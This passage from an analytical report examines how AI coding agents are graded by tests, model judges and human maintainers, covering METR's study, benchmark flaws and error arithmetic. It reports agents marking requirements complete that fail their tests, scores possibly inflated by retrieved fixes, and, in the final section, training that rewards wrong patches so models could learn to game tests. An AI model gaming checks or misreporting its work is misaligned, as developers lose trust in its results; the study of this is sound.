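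An ordinary program then checks that each verdict has evidence of the permitted type. If the evidence is missing, the judge has up to three more rounds to provide it, and the criterion scores zero if it is still missing after that. The judge therefore can't pass a feature just because the code looks right. But the program can't verify that a screenshot supports the verdict, and a working feature can still score zero if the judge fails to document it.

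In one finance application, the judge found that the application silently turned a negative amount into a positive transfer. A valid transfer also failed to update the budget page. The application scored 90.48% across all its tasks but failed overall, because Qiao and colleagues require it to meet every criterion they consider essential.

To check the judge, two people independently graded the applications for 30 of the tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with their final grades on 83.47% of 726 criteria, with a kappa of 0.651. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the overall verdicts, where small errors can add up. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of the criteria that an application meets, and these errors were independent, it would reject 26% of the applications that meet all of six essential criteria. Tasks in sudo L7 also have about six criteria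 that an attempt must meet to pass.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed tests with a browser agent. One of its 20 tasks is to build a copy of the workplace chat application Slack. The fixed tests include 129 checks of the server's programming interface and 11 of its connection to IRC, an older chat system. A browser agent then uses the web page, and the lower of the two results counts.

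Suppose the server handles every message correctly, but the registration window never closes and new users can't reach the chat. The server tests would pass, but the browser agent should catch the fault. However, if the fixed tests reject a correct program, it will still fail when the lower result is taken, just as it would if another test were added. People checked trial runs for unreliable grading before approving each task, but the paper's main text doesn't report how often the browser agent agreed with humans.

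### Fixed tests or model judges?

The best argument for fixed tests is that other people can repeat and inspect them. In GameEngineBench, for example, regrading every submission changed no verdicts. Anyone can find the unfair import in pylint-4551's test and correct it once for every future patch. A judge's output may include an explanation of its mistake, but the judge might not make the same mistake next time. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on a commercial model that its provider may update.

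The sources contain little information on how often a judge changes its verdict on the same program. In JoyFrontBench, an average of 48.6% of model-task combinations had both passes and failures across three runs. But each run included a new attempt as well as new grading, so the figure doesn't show how much of the variation came from the judge.

The effect of switching judges is clearer. Nukrai and colleagues regraded eight coding models with three other judges. The average score ranged from 0.579 with the usual judge to 0.457 with the strictest, but no judge reversed more than three of the 28 pairwise comparisons. In SWE-Cycle, replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the judge lowered the share of full-cycle tasks solved from 6.3% to 4.2% but did not change the models' ranking. Rankings may therefore be fairly reliable even when scores are not.

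These comparisons also help check whether judges favour models from their own family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fifth in EvoWeb when it was the judge and third under two of the other judges. However, different judges may overlook the same faults, and replacing one with another wouldn't reveal that. EvoWeb may also be biased towards Claude Fable 5, which wrote the follow-up requests and their tests. Fable 5 came first, though its lead was within the normal variation between runs. Humans reviewed the tests, but the tests may still suit the way Fable 5 builds such features.

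Judges are useful because they can recognise a solution nobody foresaw. An overly strict test will reject patch B every time it is run, but a judge can recognise that the patch solves the problem in another way. But a judge can't settle a question that the task leaves open, as with many of the differences PatchDiff found. The judges described here can pass a patch, fail it or give it partial marks, but none can mark it "undecided".

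A judge can also help to improve fixed tests. SWE-Judge wrote its own checking scripts in about a third of its full-cycle evaluations. One concerned the forum software NodeBB, which had to delete image files when users removed their profile pictures. SWE-Judge's test created several pictures, deleted the user's account and found three leftover files. Guan and colleagues' summary of the issue mentions removing pictures but not deleting accounts, so the judge may have taken the requirement to delete files along with the account from the reference patch. Because the requirement is now in a test, people can examine it and, if they consider it fair, rerun the test on every patch.

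## Correct behaviour and a change that maintainers would accept

Even if a grader judges a patch's behaviour perfectly, maintainers need to know more before they merge it. Suppose a contributor repairs the shop's discount code by copying the 60 lines that calculate prices into a new function and adding the missing check to the copy. Customers will pay the right price. But when the sales tax changes, a programmer will have to update both copies, and if they miss one, some customers will pay the old rate. The maintainers would probably ask the contributor to reuse the existing code.

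If two fixes produce the same output for every input, no behavioural test, whether unit or end-to-end, can pass one and fail the other. Maintainers can still accept one and reject the other, for instance because the rejected fix ignores the project's conventions, lacks documentation or edits unrelated files.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a case from jsonschema, a C++ project. The task was to print all warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, which writes to the standard error stream. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the first line to the function and wrote the others directly to the stream. Users see the correct text, but if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, only the first line of each warning will end up there. The project's maintainer considered this a reason not to merge the change.

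A patch can go unmerged for reasons unrelated to its code. Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021), in *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, studied the open-source communities OpenStack and Qt. When contributors there abandoned a strongly disputed patch, the cause was often the release schedule or somebody else's solution to the same problem.

### Turning review comments into tests

Tests can check some of what reviewers ask for. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. A contributor added a way to leave certain extra fields out of the output. It worked but changed a public format that other programs might rely on, so a reviewer suggested adding a parameter instead. One test can check that the fields are left out, and another that code written for the old format still runs. The first version was arguably incorrect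 as well as unacceptable to the maintainers, since the permitted results *R*(*x*) include whatever matters to other programs.

He and colleagues turned comments like this into 303 tasks. For each task, a language model planted a bug in a Python project and wrote separate tests for the bug and for the reviewer's requirement. The agents also received the requirement in writing. Of 644 repairs that passed the bug's tests, 221 (34%) failed the requirement's tests. Maintainers might reject a larger share of passing patches, because He and colleagues had discarded comments about naming, formatting and documentation, along with any that were too vague to test.

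### METR's maintainer study

METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, to see how they judge whole patches. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis uses the 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counts every patch that failed them as rejected.

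METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub as they would any pull request, then either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. They also estimated how far the patch had progressed towards a version they would merge. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones.

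The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before. METR didn't reveal who or what had written each patch, but the maintainers knew that some came from people and could have recognised an old patch or guessed from the style.

### Disagreement among human reviewers

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 human patches. They rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones must have been close. Competent reviewers can disagree about whether a patch is good enough to merge, and the same reviewer may decide differently on another day.

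Such disagreement is common in ordinary code review. Hirao and colleagues analysed 49,694 reviews and found that between 15% and 37% of patch revisions received both positive and negative scores. When the positive and negative scores were equally strong, the project merged the patch 71% of the time. In one case from Qt, one reviewer approved a patch and another vetoed it because it didn't cover enough. They argued for five days without agreeing, and a month later the contributor abandoned the patch.

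People agree more when the question is narrower. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters judged whether 150 automated checks correctly expressed a project's written rules, and they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.72. People who classified pull requests for *VeeReview* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.154, barely better than chance. "Would you merge this?" is a broad question, so METR needed to allow for noise in the answers.

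It did this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches, which was 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of issues, the adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. A model that scores 34% before adjustment could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. If the maintainers recognised some human patches and accepted them for that reason, the baseline is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

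### The gap between tests and maintainers

METR reports that the models' test scores averaged 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate, or 24.2 points after the adjustment. The adjustment changes only the maintainers' figure, because human patches all pass the tests. The averages behind the two gaps can therefore be calculated.

| Average over the five models | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
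|---|---|---|
| Issues with a patch that passes the tests | about 58% | about 58% |
| Issues with a patch that maintainers accept | about 23% | about 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Shortfall as a share of passing patches | about 61% | about 42% |

In its summary, METR says maintainers would not merge "roughly half" of the passing patches even after the adjustment. Based on the averages, the share appears to be a little less than half.

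The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or the reviewer was stricter. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same issue.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. If the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. For scikit-learn alone, the gap appeared to shrink.

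METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR trusts the large difference but not the exact figures, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover too narrow a range of durations.

### Faulty behaviour among the rejections

Maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, but not always because they were badly written. They could give three main reasons: the patch didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The first two concern behaviour, so if the maintainers were right, the tests had accepted an incorrect patch. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

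The mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't resolve the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them, and maintainers objected only to their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

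Other estimates suggest that quality accounts for much of the gap. Wang and colleagues' PatchDiff results imply that about 11% of passing patches were incorrect, and SWE-ABS rejected about 20% by a stricter standard. Both figures are well below 42%, although they come from different systems and projects. METR's maintainers also judged behaviour without running the tests, so some of their functional objections may be mistaken.

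### One attempt, old issues and older models

The agents had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and the 47 human patches were the final versions. METR acknowledges that many of the quality problems might disappear after one round of comments or with a better prompt. The study therefore measures how often a first draft is ready to merge, and doesn't show that the models couldn't have produced a mergeable patch.

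The review also differed from a normal one. Projects normally run their tests and a style checker on every pull request, so contributors can fix simple mistakes before anyone reads the code. METR couldn't run these tools on the old versions of the projects and told the maintainers only that the patches had passed an automated grader. The issues were also old, and the projects' standards may have changed since. If some of the human patches failed the review because of such changes, the adjustment partly corrects for them.

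### METR's smaller study of 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to compare test results with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. It passed the developers' tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and found none that a maintainer could merge as it was.

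Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code quality problems. One also had a functional fault. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch.

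In one of these tasks, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting emoji and other characters that the computer stores in several pieces. Its code passed all 26 test cases, and METR judged it functionally identical to the developers' version. But the agent's code was longer than theirs, checked the types of its inputs unnecessarily and didn't use the project's existing function for counting characters. METR estimated that the whole pull request would take 15 minutes to repair.

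Combining the two studies would be a mistake. The 2025 issues were much larger, with human patches averaging more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in 2026. The 2025 reviewers weren't maintainers and knew that an AI had written the code. They could consult the developers' patches but didn't grade any to set a baseline. They also counted missing tests as a fault, while the 2026 maintainers ignored missing tests. The 2025 reviewers accepted none of the four passing patches, but this doesn't imply that tests were worse guides that year. Reviewers who accepted 39% of passing patches, the unadjusted rate in 2026, would still reject all four about 14% of the time.

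### Evidence from newer models

None of METR's five models is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from September 2025. The closest counterpart for 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria for its 150 tasks. They marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they wouldn't merge a patch that failed one, and any such patch scores zero. In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score, with 51.8% on all tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

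These scores can't replace a new maintainer study. The blockers include tests of behaviour, so a zero may mean that the patch doesn't work. The maintainers wrote their criteria in advance, and a language model applies the ones about code quality, with the risks of any model judge. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the public leaderboard now shows version 2.0.

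Real merge decisions are plentiful but hard to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues collected 11,048 closed pull requests by AI agents and inspected 717 by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites their finding that only 35.7% of rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. It also cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so a merge doesn't always mean that a maintainer examined the code.

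Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested one part of maintainability more directly by measuring how easily agents can build on existing code. They gave agents the same request on human code and on agent code, both of which had passed hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of requests on human code and 95.9% on agent code, and no model's results differed by more than four points. Requests failed about twice as often on code with an undetected mistake.

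Hidden mistakes seem to affect an agent's next task much more than whether a human or an agent wrote the code. This is somewhat reassuring for a project that leaves most of its maintenance to agents. But the tests didn't measure how long a person would need to understand the code, which is a large part of what METR's maintainers had to consider.

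## How grading errors change a score

Wrong acceptances raise a benchmark score and wrong rejections lower it, so a score can be close to the truth even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong. The result depends on three numbers:

- *q*, the share of a system's patches that are correct
- *a*, the chance that a correct patch passes
- *b*, the chance that an incorrect patch passes

A perfect grader has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. With any other grader, correct patches that pass make up *qa* of all patches, and incorrect patches that pass make up (1 − *q*)*b*. The observed score *s* is the sum of the two:

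*s* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* = *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*)

As long as *a* is larger than *b*, anyone who knows both can solve for the true share:

*q* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose that a system submits 100 patches, 60 of them correct, and that the grader has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Incorrect patches | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

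The score of 62% is only two points too high, even though 14 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. The errors matter more to someone who wants to use one particular patch, because eight of the 62 passing patches (13%) are incorrect.

If a better system gets 80 of its 100 patches right, the same grader passes 72 correct patches and four incorrect ones, for a score of 76%. The two systems' true success rates differ by 20 points, but their scores differ by only 14, because the gap in scores equals the gap in *q* times *a* − *b*, which is 0.7 here. The better system's score is four points too low, while the other's is two points too high. The more correct patches a system writes, the more of them the grader can wrongly reject. With these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out when two-thirds of the patches are correct.

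The error rates also limit the range of possible scores. With this grader, a perfect system would score 90%, and a system that never wrote a correct patch would score 20%.

Correcting a real score requires *b*, the share of incorrect patches that pass the tests, but published error rates usually measure something else. Wang and colleagues' 11%, like the 13% in the example, is the share of passing patches that were incorrect. The three tools in their study scored 58.5% on average, of which about 6.4 points came from incorrect patches and 52.1 from correct ones. If the tests never rejected a correct patch, the other 47.9% of attempts were incorrect, and *b* was 6.4 / 47.9, or about 13%. If the tests rejected some correct patches, *b* was higher.

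The correction is also sensitive to mistakes in *b*. For a score of 62% with *a* = 0.9, the true share of correct fixes is 65% if *b* is 0.1 but 53% if *b* is 0.3.

### When the worse system scores higher

If *a* and *b* are the same for every system, the gaps between systems' scores are smaller than the true gaps, but the ranking is the same. But both numbers depend on the patches as well as the tests. Two systems can make different mistakes, and the tests may catch one system's mistakes more easily than the other's.

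| System | Correct patches (*q*) | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0.9 | 0.30 | 66% |
| Y | 65% | 0.9 | 0.05 | about 60% |

System Y writes more correct patches than System X but scores almost six points lower, because the tests catch nearly all of Y's wrong patches and miss almost a third of X's.

PatchBench contains a real case of this kind. OpenHands with GPT-5 solved slightly fewer tasks than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it ranked higher when patches were graded by rerunning the original crash input. If PatchBench's full set of checks is taken as the truth, this grader accepts every correct patch (*a* = 1). It also accepted about 93% of the incorrect patches from GPT-5, compared with 60% of those from Gemini, and this difference in *b* explains GPT-5's higher rank. On SWE-bench Verified, all 30 leading systems changed rank when SWE-ABS added tests.

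### Choosing among several attempts

Some systems write several patches for a task and submit one that passes a set of tests. This gives wrong patches more opportunities to pass. If ten patches are all incorrect and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. However, one model's patches may share the same mistake. If all ten share it, they pass or fail together and the chance stays at 5%.

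The effect is strongest on hard tasks. Suppose that only one attempt in ten is correct, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05. A system that makes one attempt per task then produces a correct patch that passes in 9% of tasks and an incorrect patch that passes in 4.5%, so a third of its passing patches are wrong. A system that makes ten independent attempts per task and submits a random passing one has a patch to submit in 77% of tasks. That patch is correct in 51% of tasks and wrong in 26%. The second system solves far more tasks, but about a third of the patches it submits are still wrong.

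If the same tests are used to select submissions and to score them, all of those wrong submissions count as successes. Measuring how many are wrong requires tests that were not used in the selection.

### How models can score 80.3% when 30% of tasks are broken

OpenAI reported that frontier models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 70%. At least 10.3 points, or about 75 of the 731 tasks, must therefore have come from broken tasks, which is about a third of the broken ones. The real share is probably larger, because this assumes that the model solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed more than half of the broken ones.

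"Broken" therefore can't mean "impossible to pass". Weak tests can explain at most part of the excess, because OpenAI's two reviews found too few tasks with weak tests to account for all of it.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Points that must come from broken tasks | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| Most that tasks with weak tests could contribute | 4.1 | 9.4 |
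| Points still unexplained | 3.6 | 5.0 |

If each task had only one main fault, the remaining points came from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading statements. A model can pass such tasks if it makes the same choice as the developers, guesses what the statement left out or follows the existing code instead of a misleading instruction. On Verified, the leading systems solved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged for these faults.

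These points may also come from fixes that the model remembered or retrieved. When Cursor's study blocked access to the fixes, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% on Pro. At that score, only 0.4 or 7.1 points have to come from broken tasks, depending on the review, and weak tests alone could account for them. The excess could therefore largely disappear without access to the fixes, though this doesn't prove that the model that scored 80.3% looked them up.

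Dividing the score by the share of sound tasks does not correct it, because the result would be 80.3 / 70, or 115%, and a score cannot exceed 100%. A better correction would need *a* and *b* for the broken tasks, and OpenAI has published neither.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

An AI agent usually writes some tests while it works and uses them to decide whether its patch is finished. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. The benchmark has 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, with 82,579 AI-written patches. The 27,749 patches that pass the official tests count as correct, and the other 54,830 count as incorrect. After near-duplicates are removed, the average task has 45 correct patches and 89 incorrect ones.

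For each task, an agent writes tests based on the issue. Lu and colleagues then run those tests on the old code, on the code with the reference patch and on the code with each of the other patches. They report four main measures:

- **Reproduction:** the share of tasks in which the agent's tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch.
- **Rejection:** the average share of incorrect patches that fail the tests. This equals 1 − *b* if every run produces a verdict.
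- **Acceptance:** the average share of correct patches that pass, which is *a*.
- **Joint success:** the share of tasks in which the tests reproduce the issue, reject every incorrect patch and accept every correct one.

| Model that wrote the tests | Reproduction | Rejection | Acceptance | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
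| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches, but also about half of the correct ones. They classified every patch correctly in only 57 of the 619 tasks (9.21%). Sol's lead over the two Claude models in the table could be due to chance.

A high rejection rate is easy to achieve, since a test that always fails rejects every incorrect patch. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of incorrect patches and accepting 76.47% of correct ones. Whether they are better than Sol's depends on their purpose. If 60% of patches are correct and every incorrect patch that isn't rejected passes, about 87% of the patches that pass Sol's tests are correct, compared with 82% for Opus 4.8. Sol's tests are therefore slightly better for choosing one good patch from many. But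 they are also more likely to reject a correct patch, which might lead the agent that wrote it to change working code.

Joint success is a very demanding measure because one wrong verdict on any of about 133 patches fails the task. If each verdict independently had a 99% chance of being right, the tests would succeed on only about 26% of tasks. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks in which a panel of systems consistently reproduced the issue, so the remaining tasks are harder than usual.

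Sol's tests accepted 79.19% of correct patches on Multilingual, compared with only 34.26% on DeepSWE, where they rejected 96.82% of incorrect patches. They achieved joint success in 16.17% of tasks on Multilingual and 2.73% on DeepSWE.

### Two disputed patches for Caddy

One task concerns Caddy, a web server. Its `default_bind` setting lists the network addresses on which the server accepts connections, and individual sites can override it. According to the issue, if someone listed more than one address, Caddy failed to read the second and wouldn't start.

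Sol's test fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch, so it reproduces the issue. It nevertheless disagrees with the official tests about these two patches:

| Patch | Official tests | Sol's test | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 65 | reject | accepts | The official tests check the order of the addresses; Sol's test ignores it |
| No. 13 | accept | rejects | Sol's test requires an error if `default_bind` is empty; the official tests do not |

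The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty setting. Sol's test rejects patch 13 for failing a requirement that has no evident justification. Patch 65 is harder to judge. If the order of the addresses affects how Caddy works, the patch is wrong and Sol's test is too weak. If it doesn't, the official tests are too strict and Sol's test gave the right verdict. SWEPatchTest counts the verdict as an error in both cases.

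Across all patches for this task, Sol's test accepted 49.1% of those labelled correct and rejected 66.2% of those labelled incorrect. An incorrect patch therefore had up to a 34% chance of passing, only about 15 points below a correct patch's chance.

To avoid bad labels, Lu and colleagues had a language model and human reviewers exclude tasks whose official tests were too weak or too strict. They acknowledge that the labels still show only which patches pass the official tests. A perfect set of tests would fail the joint measure on any task in which the official tests misjudge even one patch. The 9.21% therefore measures agreement with the official tests, and the share of tasks in which Sol's tests are right could be higher or lower.

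### Tests passed and tasks completed

Graders can also report the share of tests that a patch passes instead of a single verdict, but this number can be very misleading. An average SWE-bench task has about 121 tests, of which only nine fail before the fix. A system that changes nothing would pass the other 112, or 93%. *CodeLift* (2026), which describes a method for training coding agents, also argues that 100 trivial tests may cover a feature only as well as one difficult test does, yet count 100 times as much.

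Leaving out the pass-to-pass tests solves only part of the problem. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in a simulated company with 26 colleagues and gave them 101 development assignments. An agent starts with a short briefing and must find the remaining requirements by asking colleagues and reading company records. The two best models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed eight and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026).

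Failures spread at random could produce such a difference, but they can't explain all the results. If an assignment had six requirements and an agent met each with an independent chance of 63%, it would complete only 6% of assignments. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received all the requirements at the start, their pass rate on the fail-to-pass tests rose by about 16 points. At 79% per requirement, the same calculation predicts that they would complete 24% of assignments, but the number they completed didn't change. Most assignments must therefore contain something the models get wrong even with the full requirements, or a test that rejects correct work.

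Xuan found that Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a requirement to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when a colleague postponed an answer. Xuan also found that 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests.

In this case, a company could have accepted at most eight of the 101 assignments without further work. The share of tests passed doesn't measure this, though it can show that one unfinished patch is closer to working than another.

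### What wrong acceptances teach a model

Developers also use tests to train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that when tests determine which attempts succeeded, a wrong acceptance reinforces incorrect behaviour and a wrong rejection penalises correct behaviour. Le and colleagues argue that every wrongly accepted security patch teaches a model to write similar superficial patches, but they didn't measure this.

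In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), researchers added programming problems with weak tests to the training data. In a separate run, they added problems whose tests might reject correct programs. Both kinds of error harmed training, which either stopped improving the models too early or collapsed completely.

The type of mistake can matter more than its frequency. If a grader accepts a random 5% of wrong patches, a model can't learn which wrong patches to write, but if that 5% all delete the broken feature, the model can learn to delete features. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such systematic errors on a relatively simple task and found that, depending on their pattern, they slowed learning, caused a lasting plateau or led to collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor *a* − *b* (Youden's *J*) reliably predicted the outcome.

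*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of grading errors on software repair using SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. Two families of language models looked for grading errors, and a suspected error counted only if running code confirmed it. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong because they broke existing behaviour. For another 37.3%, the models didn't agree that the patch was correct.

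The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on several sets of 512 tasks and tested it on tasks from other projects. They trained it three times on each set.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with those the model never solved replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
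| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The extra tests covered 143 of the audited tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had passed. They lowered the model's success rate on those tasks during training by about 13 points. Most of the drop came from stricter grading rather than a worse model. When Zhang and colleagues applied the new tests to patches from a model trained without them, its success rate fell by about as much. In the terms used above, *b* fell while *q* hardly changed.

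The model trained with the extra tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often in the two runs compared. Its scores on the other projects didn't change detectably either. In training without the extra tests, the share of passing patches that would have failed them stayed at about 19% throughout. Rewarding these wrong patches therefore didn't make them noticeably more common, as Le and colleagues' argument would suggest.

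This is only weak evidence that wrong acceptances are harmless. Three-quarters of the wrong patches still earned a reward, and the training was short. The benchmarks used to compare the models also have weak tests, so a model that had learned to write fewer wrong patches might not have scored higher. Zhang and colleagues also cite a larger study, *Arctic-SWE*, in which stronger tests improved scores, although that study trained each version only once.

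Removing wrong rejections had a clearer effect. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on Verified and 2.7 points higher on Pro than those trained on the original tasks. These differences are modest, and the scores of individual runs overlapped on each benchmark.

A strict test can train a model away from correct fixes. In one example from the data-analysis library pandas, the issue asked for a warning when programmers use a certain kind of input, but didn't specify its wording. The hidden test required the developers' exact text. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed. Four others failed only because of the wording. The training method compares each attempt's score with the group's average, which was 0.25, so it favoured the two passing attempts and discouraged the four that had done what the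 issue asked.

Developers often try to remove bad training tasks by dropping those that a model never solves. Among the original tasks, 74% of those never solved had tests that rejected correct fixes. Such tasks waste computing time without teaching the model much, because when every attempt fails, there is no difference between attempts to learn from. The pandas task does more harm because the model sometimes passes it, and a filter based on success rates would keep it.
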